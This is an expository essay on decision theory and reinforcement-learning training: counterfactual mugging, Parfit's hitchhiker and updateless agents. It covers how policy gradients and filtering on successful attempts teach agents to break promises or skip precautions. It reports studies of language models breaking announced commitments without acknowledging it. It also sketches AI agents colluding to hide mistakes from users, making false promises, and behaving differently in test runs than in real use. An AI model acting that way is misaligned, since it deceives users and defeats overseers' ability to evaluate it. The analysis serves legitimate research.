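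Complying with Omega is harder to defend when the stakes are higher. In one commenter's version, Omega would have explained how to build safe AI if the coin had landed differently, but now asks you to murder 15 people. Another commenter replied that at such stakes, you are more likely to have gone insane than to have met Omega. This is a reason to doubt that the offer is real, but it doesn't settle whether complying would be right if it were.

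The same discussion introduced No-mega, a predictor that gives $10,000 to anyone who would refuse to pay Omega. Suppose you expect to meet No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise. A policy of paying Omega is then worth $4,950(1 − p) on average, and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000p. Refusing is better if p is above about 33%. A strictly updateless agent that began with even odds would therefore refuse Omega's request, even after meeting Omega.

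The dispute matters less for someone designing an agent than for the person holding the $100. The designer chooses before any coin lands, so even a causal decision theorist would build an agent that pays, if Omega's game were the only one the agent was likely to face. The designer still has to decide which games are likely and which probabilities to use.

### Plans abandoned on reconsideration

Economists have studied a similar conflict since Robert Strotz's *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955). Strotz considered a person who plans their spending over time but gives special weight to the present. When they reconsider the plan later, that later moment has become the present, so they abandon the plan even though nothing unexpected has happened. They can bind themselves to a plan in advance, or choose the best plan that they will actually follow.

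Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that a government can have this problem even if its goals never change. Patents encourage people to invent things. But once an invention exists, the government can do more good by letting everyone copy it. Inventors who expect this will invent less. In another of the paper's examples, a government wants nobody to build houses on a flood plain. If people build there anyway, it will be worth protecting them with dams, so people who foresee this build there.

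The patent case has the same structure as Parfit's hitchhiker. The inventor, like the driver, acts first and relies on a prediction of what the other side will do later. Kydland and Prescott proposed that governments follow fixed rules instead of choosing the best action at each moment. This only requires an institution that makes breaking the rule difficult, much like Nesov's $1,000 contract, so nobody has to believe that honouring a patent is the best choice once the invention exists.

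People facing Strotz's problem may also not know how much commitment they need. Ali (2011), in *Learning Self-Control*, modelled a person who learns about their own temptations from experience and chooses how far to bind themselves. Even a rational learner can remain partly ignorant forever, although Ali also identifies the conditions under which learning becomes complete. So experience alone may not teach an agent which commitments it needs.

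### Whose uncertainty counts

An ex ante judgement needs a prior, the probabilities someone assigns before making any observations. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* (2009) asks where the 0.5 in Nesov's calculation comes from. With an ordinary coin, it seems natural to judge from the moment before the toss. But suppose Omega uses a distant digit of π instead, and pays if it is even and asks for money if it is odd. The digit could never have been different, so the odds are even only for someone who does not know it.

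Abram Demski used this version to question a common aim in AI safety, which is to have an AI learn what a person values and then pursue those values using its own beliefs. In *Policy Alignment* (2018), he imagines an AI that starts out knowing the first million digits of π and helps a person who knows fewer than a hundred. If the digit is odd, paying has an expected value of −$100 by the AI's beliefs, even when judged in advance, but $4,950 by the person's. The AI will refuse, and the person will wish that it had paid.

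Demski proposes that the AI should choose whatever action the person would expect to be best, given the person's own probabilities as well as their values. He compares this to updateless choice, in which an agent avoids conflict with its later self by always judging from its original viewpoint. The AI similarly avoids conflict with the person by judging from the person's viewpoint. The proposal also avoids the need to separate what people believe from what they value, which cannot be fully done from behaviour alone. For example, someone who ignores a possibility may think it very unlikely or may not care what happens if it is true.

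The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected in the comments that an AI that knows the digit should refuse to pay, and should stop Omega from taking the person's money if it can. He compared this AI to one that knows the winning lottery numbers, which he said should buy the ticket even if the person would object because they don't know that the AI knows.

Demski replied that the person would approve of buying lottery tickets if they thought the AI's beliefs about lotteries were reliable, and would be right to object if they had good reason to think otherwise. He also offered a different example for readers who would not pay Omega. A predictor puts $1,000 in a box if it expects the AI to take only half of the money, and $10 if it expects the AI to take all of it. An AI that starts out knowing how much is in the box will take everything, and so will find $10. From the viewpoint of a person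 who does not know the amount, taking half is the better policy because it yields $500.

Shah answered that if the AI's prior already includes a proof of what the predictor does, the AI's own choice is settled too. Without that proof, an AI that uses its own beliefs and a good decision theory could also get the $500. Demski agreed that removing the proof would work, but said it raises the problem of how much else to remove. An agent that starts out knowing too little can't work out what its policies would lead to.

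Shah's argument about π is stronger than Demski's. The person wishes the AI had paid only because they don't know the digit, and they would agree with the AI if they learned it. The box is a better example for Demski, because the AI's knowledge changes what the predictor does and leaves the person poorer. Using the AI's extra knowledge helps when nobody is responding to how the AI will use it, as with the lottery or the database trial, but can do harm when somebody is.

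Demski's proposal also helps when the AI and the person disagree about a plan. If the AI expects good results, the person expects a disaster, and there is no time to find out who is right, an AI that judges from the person's viewpoint will hold back. But people's beliefs can be poor or inconsistent, and the AI can only estimate them. Shah added that an AI could gain approval by changing what the person believes, which might amount to manipulation.

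### Lizard World

Using the AI's own prior creates a different problem if the prior is broad. An agent that has to learn about the world needs to start with many possibilities open, including strange ones. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024; UDT stands for updateless decision theory) describes an agent whose prior includes a Lizard World, where lizards richly reward any agent whose policy is to update on what it observes, and so to refuse offers like Omega's. An updateless agent on Earth may then refuse Omega to earn the lizards' reward, even though it can see that it is not in Lizard World.

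Demski gives Lizard World a prior probability of 50%, but even at one in a million, a reward worth more than about $4.95 billion would outweigh Omega's offer. An updateless agent never lowers the weight it gives to Lizard World, even after seeing evidence about Earth. The same applies to any world with a large enough reward, so an agent with a broad prior could end up obeying many different imaginary beings.

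A variant of Nesov's problem shows the same failure to learn with an ordinary coin. Omega returns every week to ask for another $100 over the same toss. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have paid the agent $10,000 every week. If the agent values each dollar equally, the calculation is the same every time, so a strictly updateless agent pays forever. By the hundredth week, it has paid $10,000 over a toss whose result it has known from the start.

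One remedy is for the agent to update on every fact eventually, but slowly. It could then pay Omega at first and stop later. In a dialogue Demski imagines, a critic objects that an updateless agent departs from the locally best action only when its prior contains a good reason to, and that slow updating makes it ignore good reasons. Demski answers that a reason found in the prior is only as good as the prior, and a broad prior contains a lot of nonsense. He claims only that some compromise is necessary, not that agents must follow the slow-updating rule.

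He also sketches a compromise based on bargaining. Suppose you have $500 and Omega will ask five times about the same toss. He treats heads and tails as two negotiators who would each get nothing without a deal, and chooses the number of payments that maximizes the product of their final wealth.

| Payments agreed | Wealth if heads | Wealth if tails | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
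| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

The best deal is to pay twice, which gives heads some of the benefit without too great a loss to tails. Demski's *Geometric UDT* (2025) turns this idea into a definite rule, with the updating policy as the fallback if the hypotheses cannot agree. In the original problem, which has a single toss, tails only loses by paying and heads has nothing to offer in return, so the fallback applies unless the payment is part of a larger bargain.

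Lizard World also weakens the conclusions people draw from one-off problems. A description of counterfactual mugging gives the agent the right probabilities, whereas a real agent has to learn that Omega exists, is honest and predicts well. If updateless choice interferes with that learning, its right answer in the textbook problem is little evidence of how a real agent would do. An agent that had learned nothing could do anything in its first and only decision. The argument is limited because an agent can learn about a situation it hasn't faced from other agents' experience or from reliable testimony. But it needs some such history before we can conclude much from its choice.

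Repetition with a new coin each time is much easier to learn from. Over 100 tosses, an agent that always pays can expect to lose $5,000 on tails and gain $500,000 on heads, all within its own experience. (Whether a training method credits the payments for those gains is a separate question.)

### Commitments worth losing

Losing a commitment is not always bad, although in most of the examples so far it was. Some commitments are threats, and an agent can also make promises that harm the person it works for.

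Suppose an AI agent negotiates for a company and threatens to cancel a supplier's contract unless the price falls by 10. Nine suppliers in ten give in. When one refuses, carrying out the threat costs the company 50. Before the supplier responds, the threat is worth an average of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = +4 to the company. Once a supplier has refused, carrying it out only loses money, just as paying does for the rescued hitchhiker. Reward that counts only what happens after the refusal would teach the agent to back down. That may be a good thing, because suppliers lose an average of 9 from the lower prices. The threat therefore leaves the two sides worse off by a combined average of 5, even before counting what a cancelled contract costs the supplier.

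Promises can be just as harmful. Two AI agents might agree to hide each other's mistakes from their users, with one going first and relying on the other to do the same later. If training has made both unable to keep the promise, the scheme fails because neither has a reason to go first, just as the driver has no reason to rescue an untrustworthy hitchhiker from the desert.

Refusing to give in to threats is also a commitment, but it is harder to judge. *Functional Decision Theory* gives an example in which a blackmailer can release information that would cost the victim $1,000,000, and demands $1,000 not to release it. The blackmailer makes the threat only after predicting that the victim will pay. Someone who always refuses does better than someone who pays, provided the blackmailer mistakes refusers for payers less than once in 1,000 times. But when the blackmailer does make this mistake,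 the refuser loses $1,000,000 to save $1,000. A company might want its agent to have this policy, but it would need to trust an estimate of the blackmailer's error rate, which is very difficult to measure.

Agents can also commit before they understand their situation. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) illustrates this with Chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Alice's opponent can predict her, so the opponent swerves if she is committed to driving straight whatever happens. But the commitment risks a crash if the opponent might be a "crazy" one who always drives straight. If Alice loses 10 points in a crash and 1 point by swerving, committing is worthwhile only if the chance of a crazy opponent is below 10%. If she has never thought of that possibility, she will commit even when the chance is higher.

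Macé and colleagues worry that advanced AI systems could make catastrophic commitments in this way, because whoever commits first gains an advantage and so has a reason not to stop and think. They propose that an agent that discovers a new possibility should work out what prior it ought to have had at the start, then follow the policy that would have been best under that prior. An ordinary opponent can exploit this by driving straight to make Alice think of crazy opponents and swerve. Macé and colleagues still prefer such an agent to one that never reconsiders.

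A trainer therefore needs a narrower test than whether a commitment, judged in advance, is good for the agent. The commitment should be good for the people the agent serves, acceptable in its effects on others, and open to revision if it proves to rest on an oversight. Paying a supplier who has already delivered usually passes this test, while cancelling a contract to make a threat credible often fails it. Both actions only lower the reward counted from the moment they fall due, so a trainer who wants to keep the first and remove the second needs other evidence, such as an overseer's judgement of the decision before its outcome is known.

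## What learning algorithms do with promises that fall due later

Philosophers dispute whether paying Omega is rational, but we can calculate what ordinary training does to an agent in Omega's game. It teaches the agent to refuse, even though agents that refuse earn less. Training can teach an agent to pay only if the training accounts for how the agent's policy affects the prediction.

### The missing term

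Let x be the probability that the agent pays when asked, and suppose that on heads Omega awards the $10,000 with probability x. The agent's average return is then

½ × 10,000x − ½ × 100x = 4,950x

The slope is +4,950 at every x, so an agent that maximized its ex ante return would move to x = 1.

A policy gradient estimates the slope from the agent's actions and the returns that followed them. On heads the agent takes no action, so training has no choice to make more or less likely. On tails, paying leads to −100 and refusing leads to 0. The derivatives of the log-probabilities of paying and refusing are 1/x and −1/(1 − x), so the expected estimate is

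½ × [x × (−100) × 1/x + (1 − x) × 0 × (−1/(1 − x))] = −50

The other +5,000 of the true slope comes from Omega, which awards the prize more often to agents with a higher x. The estimate leaves this out because it treats the chance of winning as fixed.

A baseline does not help. At x = ½ the average return is 2,475, so paying has an advantage of −2,575 and refusing has an advantage of −2,475. Training discourages whichever action the agent took, but it discourages paying by 100 more. Extra data helps an agent keep a precaution against a rare loss, but here it only makes the estimate of −50 more precise. As training proceeds, the average return falls from 2,475 to zero. A developer who trained an agent on this game alone would notice the fall, but could easily miss it if the game were one of thousands of tasks.

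An agent that starts out trustworthy can be slow to lose the habit of paying. As with backups, updates shrink when the agent nearly always makes the same choice. An agent that pays 99.9% of the time changes about 250 times more slowly than one that pays half the time, so its habit might outlast a short training run.

*Performative Policy Gradient* (Basu, Das and colleagues, 2025) gives the missing term a general form, for environments that shift in response to an agent's policy. It proves that the correct gradient is the usual one plus two terms, one for how rewards change with the policy and one for how the probabilities of events change with it. In Omega's game, the reward term supplies the whole +5,000. In one of the paper's examples, a bank's approval rate affects the credit scores of future applicants. To use the method, the bank needs a model of that effect, which it could estimate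 from past lending. A developer would find it much harder to estimate how much more people would trust a model that kept its promises 1% more often.

### Set-ups that teach an agent to pay

Suppose Omega makes its prediction by running the agent. If the coin lands heads, Omega shows the agent the same request for $100 and awards the prize if the agent pays in that run. If training counts the run as one of the agent's own steps, heads episodes also contain a choice. Paying in the run earns $10,000 and refusing earns $0, which adds ½ × 10,000 = +5,000 to the estimate. This brings the total to +4,950, which is the correct value.

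This still works when Omega's predictions are very poor. If Omega runs the agent in a fraction s of heads episodes and otherwise guesses at random, the slope is 5,000s − 50, which is positive when s is above 1%. At that threshold, Omega is right about 50.5% of the time, which is also the accuracy at which paying becomes worthwhile ex ante.

Training must credit a run with the reward it later leads to. Suppose a customer tests a model before deciding whether to rely on it. If the developer's training data includes the test as a separate task with no reward, training won't credit the model's actions during the test with the benefit of passing.

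The agent must also be unable to tell Omega's test run from a real request. If it can tell them apart, it may pay with probability y in the test run and a different probability x for a real request, for an average return of 5,000y − 50x. Training then raises y and lowers x, so the agent learns to pay in the test run and refuse real requests.

Another approach is to search over whole policies. The trainer makes several variants of the agent, measures each one's average return, and moves towards the better ones. A variant that pays 40% of the time averages $1,980, and one that pays 60% of the time averages $2,970. Dividing the $990 difference by the 0.2 change in the probability of paying gives the correct slope of $4,950, and the trainer doesn't need to know why one variant earns more. Because individual returns range from −$100 to $10,000, each variant needs about 150 episodes before the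 expected difference is twice its standard error.

This search fails if Omega bases all its predictions on an earlier version of the agent, since every variant then has the same chance of the prize. It also fails if the trainer measures only episodes where the coin landed tails. In both cases, variants that pay more earn less.

*Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) proved that a method of this kind can find the best policy in a broad class of environments that respond to the agent. Earlier methods relied on repeated retraining, in which the trainer finds the best policy for the current environment, deploys it, lets the environment react and starts again. This process aims for a stable policy, which *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines as one that no other policy would beat in the environment it has produced.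 In Omega's game, refusing is stable but paying is not, because an agent that Omega expects to pay could save $100 by refusing. Retraining would therefore arrive at refusal in one round.

Chen and Huang's method perturbs the policy slightly and compares the returns. Their guarantee requires the environment to respond smoothly to the policy. The training objective must also include a bonus for random behaviour that is large enough relative to that response.

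Searching over whole policies is possible for language models. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025) reports strong results on several benchmarks from searching over all the parameters of models with billions of parameters. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) used the same approach to reward a model for its combined behaviour in two separate conversations. In one, the model answered a factual question, and in the other, it said whether it knew the answer. A correct answer earned 1 point, and an accurate statement about whether the model knew it earned another. Park and colleagues created variants of the model by adding random noise to its parameters, scored each variant, and moved the model towards those with higher scores.

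For a model with 3 billion parameters, a measure of how well its statements distinguished questions it got right from those it got wrong rose from 0.29 to 1.02, where 0 is chance. Park and colleagues chose this method because standard training cannot pass gradients between separate conversations. A policy gradient could still reward both answers if the trainer treated them as steps of one episode, much like counting Omega's run as part of the episode. Their experiment showed that training can reward a model in one conversation for how its behaviour fits with its behaviour in another, though it involved no predictor or promise.

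### Learners that estimate the value of each action

Many reinforcement-learning methods estimate how much reward each action leads to and favour the action with the highest estimate. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies what these value-based learners do when rewards depend on the agent's policy as well as its action.

One of their examples is a version of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory. The agent can take only a closed box, or take it together with an open box that contains a reward of 5. A predictor puts 10 in the closed box with probability p, which is also the agent's probability of taking only that box. The average return is 5 + 5p, so the best policy is to always take only the closed box, which earns 10. But at any fixed p, taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking one. A value-based learner estimates this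 difference, so it learns to take both boxes and ends up with 5. An ordinary policy gradient makes the same mistake because it estimates the slope of the average return with respect to p as −5, when the true slope is +5.

Bell and colleagues explain this with ratifiability, an idea from philosophy. A policy is ratifiable if every action it might take has the highest expected reward, given that the agent follows that policy. They proved that if a value-based learner settles on a policy, that policy must be ratifiable. The proof assumes that the learner eventually chooses the action it rates highest almost every time, and that its estimates become accurate for the policy it settles on. Neither taking one box nor paying Omega is ratifiable.

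If the learner stops trying some actions, its estimates for those actions can stay wrong, and the theorem requires only that the actions it still takes be equally good. Any policy that always takes the same action meets this weaker condition, so an agent that always pays Omega and never tries refusing could go on paying. Too little exploration can keep an agent from discovering a useful precaution, but here exploration leads the agent to break its promise.

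Some learners never settle on a policy. In the Death in Damascus problem, you choose between two cities, and Death goes to the one he predicts you will choose. The best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to choose at random with equal odds. A learner that nearly always takes its top-rated action never randomizes evenly, so it can't converge on this policy.

Policy dependence does not always cause trouble. Some value-based learners find the best policy in rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who knows their policy. The error can also favour too much caution. Bell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that chooses each day at random between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers don't know which style it has chosen and treat it the same either way, so careful driving causes fewer accidents and looks better. Once the car is widely known to be careful, other drivers cut in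 front of it, and it loses time and some of the safety benefit.

### Reasoning as if one might be the prediction

Decision theory has a counterpart to counting the predictor's run as one of the agent's steps. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) asked whether an agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT), judging each act by its effects, could still arrive at the best ex ante policy. Anthropics here means reasoning about which of several possible observers one is, and they suggest that an agent facing a predictor should allow that it might be inside the prediction.

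In Omega's game, this means that half of the requests for $100 are real and half occur in Omega's runs. Paying loses $100 in the first case and wins $10,000 in the second, so it gains $4,950 on average. Even a causal decision theorist who believed this would pay. The credence in each possibility is proportional to how often it occurs, and a policy gradient weights the two kinds of step in the same way.

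Cooper and colleagues proved that this works whenever the predictor's response varies smoothly with the agent's policy, even if the predictor doesn't run the agent. The policy that is best ex ante then passes the act-by-act test, but so does any other policy whose average return would not rise with a small shift towards any action.

This matters in their example of two twins, Dorothea and Theodora, who must each choose whether to testify against the other. Theodora makes the choice twice, with no memory of the first time, and must stay silent both times for it to count. She is more likely to stay silent if Dorothea is, along an S-shaped curve. Three of Dorothea's policies pass the test:

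| Dorothea's chance of staying silent | Her average payoff |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.08 |
| about 36% | 1.68 |
| about 88% | 2.19 |

The middle policy is the worst one. A learner that followed the true slope would reach the best policy if it started above 36%, but would end up always testifying if it started below that. So correctly crediting the effect on the predictor doesn't guarantee the best result.

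The approach can fail altogether if the predictor's response jumps. Suppose Omega rewards only agents that are certain to pay. The average return is then −$50x for every x below 1 and jumps to $4,950 at x = 1, so small increases in x only lower the return until x reaches 1. An agent that always leaves some chance of each action, as a language model normally does when it samples its words, could never get the reward. Cooper and colleagues proved that in some problems with jumps, no reasonable beliefs about being inside the prediction make act-by-act reasoning support the best policy.

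The agent and its simulated copy must also randomize independently. In another of their examples, an agent may pay $1 to take one of two boxes, or take neither. A predictor has already run the agent once and put $3 in the box the agent did not take in that run, or in a random box if it took neither. If the two runs are independent, the agent should choose a box by tossing a coin, which earns it 50 cents on average. If both runs use the same coin toss, the agent always picks the empty box, so it should take neither. But an agent reasoning act by act would still take a box, because whichever box the simulated agent is less likely to take has at least an even chance of holding the $3.

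A policy gradient that credits both runs with the final return avoids this mistake. When the runs share a coin toss, the agent never picks the full box, so taking a box always earns −1 and taking neither earns 0.

### Infra-Bayesian agents

An agent can avoid these difficulties if it compares whole policies from the start. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a small agent of this kind. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory for agents that have no good basis for assigning probabilities to some possibilities. The agent keeps a set of hypotheses and chooses the policy with the best worst case among them. When an observation rules out a possibility, the agent carries forward the value its policy would have had there as a fixed amount. In Omega's game, an agent that had seen tails would therefore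 still count the 5,000x expected from heads, and would pay.

The experiments included Newcomb's problem but not counterfactual mugging. The open box held 1, and the closed box held 10 if the predictor expected the agent to leave the open one. The agent took only the closed box when the predictor's accuracy was above 55% and took both boxes when it was below, which is optimal.

However, the result is weak evidence about learning, because Aryal and colleagues gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. It calculated the average return of each candidate policy and chose the policy with the highest. Since the agent had no doubt about its environment, considering the worst case made no difference. Any agent that compared policies using the same information would have done as well.

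In another experiment, the agent did have to learn which of two options was better. It chose between them repeatedly, and one gave a reward of 1 with a probability of 30%, the other with a probability of 70%. In risky worlds, the 70% option could also lose 1,000. When 99% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent had a catastrophe rate of 4%, compared with 65% for a standard agent that believed only 1% were risky. A standard agent with the correct belief did just as well as the infra-Bayesian one. When 99% of worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's median shortfall from the best possible policy was 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a standard agent with the correct belief. The method thus protects an agent against badly wrong probabilities, but the agent gives up a lot of reward when the danger is rare.

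### Where the hitchhiker's episode begins

In Parfit's hitchhiker, a policy gradient fails even when we reward the agent for the whole trip, which includes both the rescue and the payment, because the traveller chooses whether to pay only after the driver has rescued him.

Let x be the traveller's probability of paying once he is in the city. With the 99% accuracy used earlier, the driver rescues him with probability 0.01 + 0.98x. The table gives the slope each training method would estimate at x = ½, in dollars of average return. The second method assumes the driver decides by running the traveller's policy once and misreads the result 1% of the time.

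| Training method | Episode starts in the desert | Episode starts in the city |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy gradient | −500 | −1,000 |
| Policy gradient that counts the driver's run as a step | +979,010 | −1,000 |
| Search over whole policies | +979,010 | −1,000 |

An ordinary policy gradient gives −500 because the traveller reaches the city half the time and paying there costs him $1,000. The rescue adds the same amount to his return whether or not he then pays, so it doesn't push the gradient towards either action. If the episode starts in the city, every method teaches him to refuse to pay, because he is already safe whatever his policy. Training must therefore include the driver's decision and link it to the traveller's policy.

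The problem is easier to solve if the traveller can bind himself. Suppose he can sign an irrevocable payment order while still in the desert, and the driver rescues anyone who does. Signing costs $1,000 and leads to a rescue worth $1,000,000, so the benefit now comes after the action that earns it. An agent trained with an ordinary policy gradient can learn to sign, as long as the return for signing includes the rescue. The payment order plays the same role in training as the contract in Nesov's problem, and this kind of binding commitment may be the most practical way to make an AI agent's promises reliable.

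### Promises in long conversations

People who delegate work to a language model are in the driver's position. They commit money or time first, and how far their trust is repaid then depends on the model (*Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, 2026).

Suppose a coding agent asks a user to approve a change now and promises to document it later. The approval raises the agent's reward by 20, and writing the documentation lowers it by 2. If users approve only because this agent usually keeps its word, keeping the promise gives the agent a net reward of 18.

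Training can easily miss this benefit. If it starts from a saved conversation in which the user has already approved the change, every attempt includes the same reward of 20, and the baseline subtracts it. Attempts that skip the documentation then score 2 higher. If training rewards each turn separately, the turn in which the agent writes the documentation receives only the −2, even when training starts from the beginning of the conversation.

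Training on complete conversations with a simulated user can make the problem worse. If the simulated user doesn't know how the agent behaved in other conversations, it can respond only to how convincing the promise sounds. The agent gains 20 by making a convincing promise and then saves 2 by breaking it, so it learns to make promises that it won't keep.

A longer episode can fix this if the same user comes back with another job and approves the next change only if the agent kept its last promise. Writing the documentation lowers reward by 2 now and raises it by 20 later, so an ordinary policy gradient will encourage it, as long as the return for the first job includes the reward from the second. The agent still gains nothing by keeping a promise on the last job, so trainers could make the end unpredictable. If another job follows with probability q, keeping the promise raises expected reward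 when 20q is greater than 2, or when q is above 10%. But this teaches the agent to protect its reputation, and it might still break a promise when it could tell that nobody would return.

### Whether language models keep costly promises

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained language models in different ways and then measured whether they keep promises when doing so puts them at a disadvantage. The closest studies test already trained models, so they can show how often models break promises but not whether outcome-based reward is the cause.

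Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine models in six one-shot games. They told each model what it had publicly announced and what the others had announced, and instructed it to maximize its own outcome. On average, models departed from their announcement in 56.6% of scenarios. They did so in 38.4% of cases where they could gain at the group's expense, and in 72.9% of cases where they could gain without harming the group. In most cases where a model broke its promise, its written reasoning did not acknowledge doing so.

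These figures probably overstate how readily models break their own promises. The models had not chosen the announcements, nobody had yet given them anything in return, and their instructions were to maximize their payoff.

A follow-up, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), let models make their own announcements. Groups of five agents played the same six games for 10 rounds, and in each round every agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then acted. How often agents broke their word depended heavily on the game. Claude Opus 4.6 never did so in a game where the group's reward depended on whoever made the least effort, but did so 61.9% of the time when one player had to volunteer to take a loss for everyone. Llama 4 Maverick's rate ranged from 10.2% to 98.6%, and GPT-5.2's from 15.3% to 96.7%.

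Breaking an announcement sometimes helped the group. In a game where diners split the bill equally, Llama agents usually announced that they would order the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one. They broke their word in 98.4% of cases, but this left the group better off. GPT-5.2 agents broke their word almost as often, but they all ordered the expensive dish, which left everyone worse off.

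Repetition sometimes made agents more honest, as one would expect when others can respond to a broken promise. In the same dining game, Claude agents broke all their announcements in the first round, 6% in the second, and between 12% and 28% in later rounds. But GPT-5.2 agents broke more than 90% of theirs in every round of that game, and in the volunteering game they broke their word more often as the rounds went on. The models' parameters did not change during play, so these changes were responses to the text of earlier rounds.

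Trust games come closer to the hitchhiker's situation. One player sends points to another, who then decides how many to return. In a one-shot game, returning anything only lowers the second player's payoff. *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (2025) reports that language models still returned well over zero, even when playing a selfish character. The models had made no explicit promise, but whatever training they had received had not removed their tendency to reciprocate trust when it no longer benefited them. They may have acquired this tendency from human writing, and training changes an agent slowly when it almost always pays, which would help preserve the tendency.

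Researchers could test this directly by training copies of one model on a repeated trust game in which the amount a partner sends depends on how often the current model repays. Some copies would train from the start of the game and others only from after the partner has sent the points. The calculations above predict that both groups would learn to keep the points if trained with an ordinary policy gradient and a new partner in every episode. With a search over whole policies, only the copies trained from the start should learn to repay.

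## Training on the attempts that turned out well

Policy gradient methods learn from bad outcomes as well as good ones, but several simpler methods train the agent to copy what it did in successful attempts. These methods either discard the failures or don't penalize the decisions that led to them, which removes the only evidence that a precaution is worth taking.

### Ways of copying success

The most common version is rejection-sampling fine-tuning. A model attempts many tasks, a checking program or a second model picks out the successful attempts, and the developer trains a model to reproduce them. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes this as a standard way to train language-model agents. In *Marathoner* (2026), the teacher model Kimi K3 attempted 53,000 tasks with each of three sets of agent software. The developers kept the 40,820 successful attempts, about a quarter of all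 attempts, and trained a 9-billion-parameter model on them.

A return-conditioned policy also learns from the failures. The developer labels every attempt with its return, then trains a model to predict the agent's action from the situation and the label. To use the model, the developer sets the label to a high return, and the model takes the actions that usually went with such a return in the data. *Reward-Conditioned Policies* (2019), an early paper, points out that even a mediocre attempt correctly shows how to get the return it got. The best-known version, the Decision Transformer (2021), uses the same kind of neural network as a language model.

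Hindsight relabelling changes the goal instead. If a robot is told to put a cup on the shelf but leaves it on the table, the trainer relabels the attempt as a successful example of putting a cup on the table. This is easy when the trainer can directly observe what the robot achieved. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the method to robots that follow instructions in ordinary language, using a second model to infer which instruction a failed attempt satisfied.

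### What a filter does to backups and promises

Suppose an agent makes the backup in half of its episodes, and each of those has a return of −2. In another 47.5% of episodes, it skips the backup, nothing goes wrong and the return is 0. In the remaining 2.5%, it skips the backup and the return is −100. The best 47.5% of returns therefore all come from episodes in which the agent skipped the backup and was lucky.

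| Episodes kept for training | Share with a backup | Average return of a model that copies them |
|---|---|---|
| All | 50% | −3.50 |
| Best 97.5% (all except the losses) | 51.3% | −3.46 |
| Best 60% | 20.8% | −4.38 |
| Best 47.5% | 0% | −5.00 |

A model trained on the best 47.5% of episodes never makes a backup, and it does worse than the agent it learned from. Collecting more episodes does not help, because the proportions stay the same. Repeating the process does not help either, because the new model produces no episodes with a backup for the next filter to keep. The filter reduces the share of episodes with a backup unless it keeps at least 95% of all episodes.

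A return-conditioned policy trained on all of these episodes also skips every backup if the developer asks for a return of 0, the best in the data. If the developer asks for −2, it makes every backup and gets exactly −2. The model has learned the right policy, but the developer has to know not to ask for the best return.

When a task involves a promise, a strict filter selects successful liars. Suppose the data for Parfit's hitchhiker come from equal numbers of travellers who always pay and travellers who never do. The driver rescues 99% of the first kind and 1% of the second. If the trainer keeps every rescued traveller, 99% of the examples show someone paying. If the trainer keeps only the highest returns, every example shows someone who fooled the driver and kept the $1,000. A model that copies these examples will never pay, and the driver will leave it in the desert 99% of the time.

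### The gambling task

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, demonstrated the problem with a task that has three actions. One always earns 1. The other two are gambles, one of which earns 1 half the time but averages −2.5. The data come from an agent that chose at random. Among the attempts that earned exactly 1, two-thirds took the sure reward and one-third won the gamble. A return-conditioned policy that receives a request for 1 copies these proportions, so its average return is

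⅔ × 1 + ⅓ × (−2.5) = −0.17

although it could have had 1 every time. This calculation already assumes unlimited data.

Paster and colleagues then proved which goals such a policy can reliably achieve, given unlimited data and a model that copies it perfectly. A goal, which can be a return or any other label attached to an attempt, is reliably achievable exactly when knowing the label doesn't help predict what the environment will do next, given the history of the attempt so far. A return of 1 in the gambling task fails this condition because the gamble always wins in attempts with that label but wins only half the time in reality. In the database example, a return of 0 also fails, because the alteration is always harmless in episodes with that label. A return of −2 passes because a job with a backup earns −2 whether or not the alteration does damage.

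The first version of the theorem wrongly included policies that depend only on the current situation. Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) gave a counterexample in *Dichotomy of Control*. The corrected version requires a policy with memory of the whole attempt, although Paster and colleagues report that policies without memory also work well in practice.

### Taking luck out of the label

Their remedy, ESPER, replaces each attempt's return with the average return of a group of similar attempts. The hard part is forming groups that do not separate lucky attempts from unlucky ones.

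ESPER does this with two networks. A sorting network assigns each attempt to a group, and a prediction network uses the history and the group to predict what the environment will do next. Training adjusts the sorting network to make those predictions worse. If one group contained only winning gambles, the prediction network could use the group to predict the win, so training breaks that group up. Putting every attempt in one group would be enough to stop the group from helping these predictions, so training also rewards the sorting network when its groups help predict the agent's actions. ESPER then trains a return-conditioned policy on the attempts, labeling each with its group's average return.

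In the database example, the ideal groups are the jobs with a backup, labelled −2, and the jobs without one, labelled −5. Lucky and unlucky jobs without a backup now share a label. The best label is −2, and an agent asked for it makes a backup every time.

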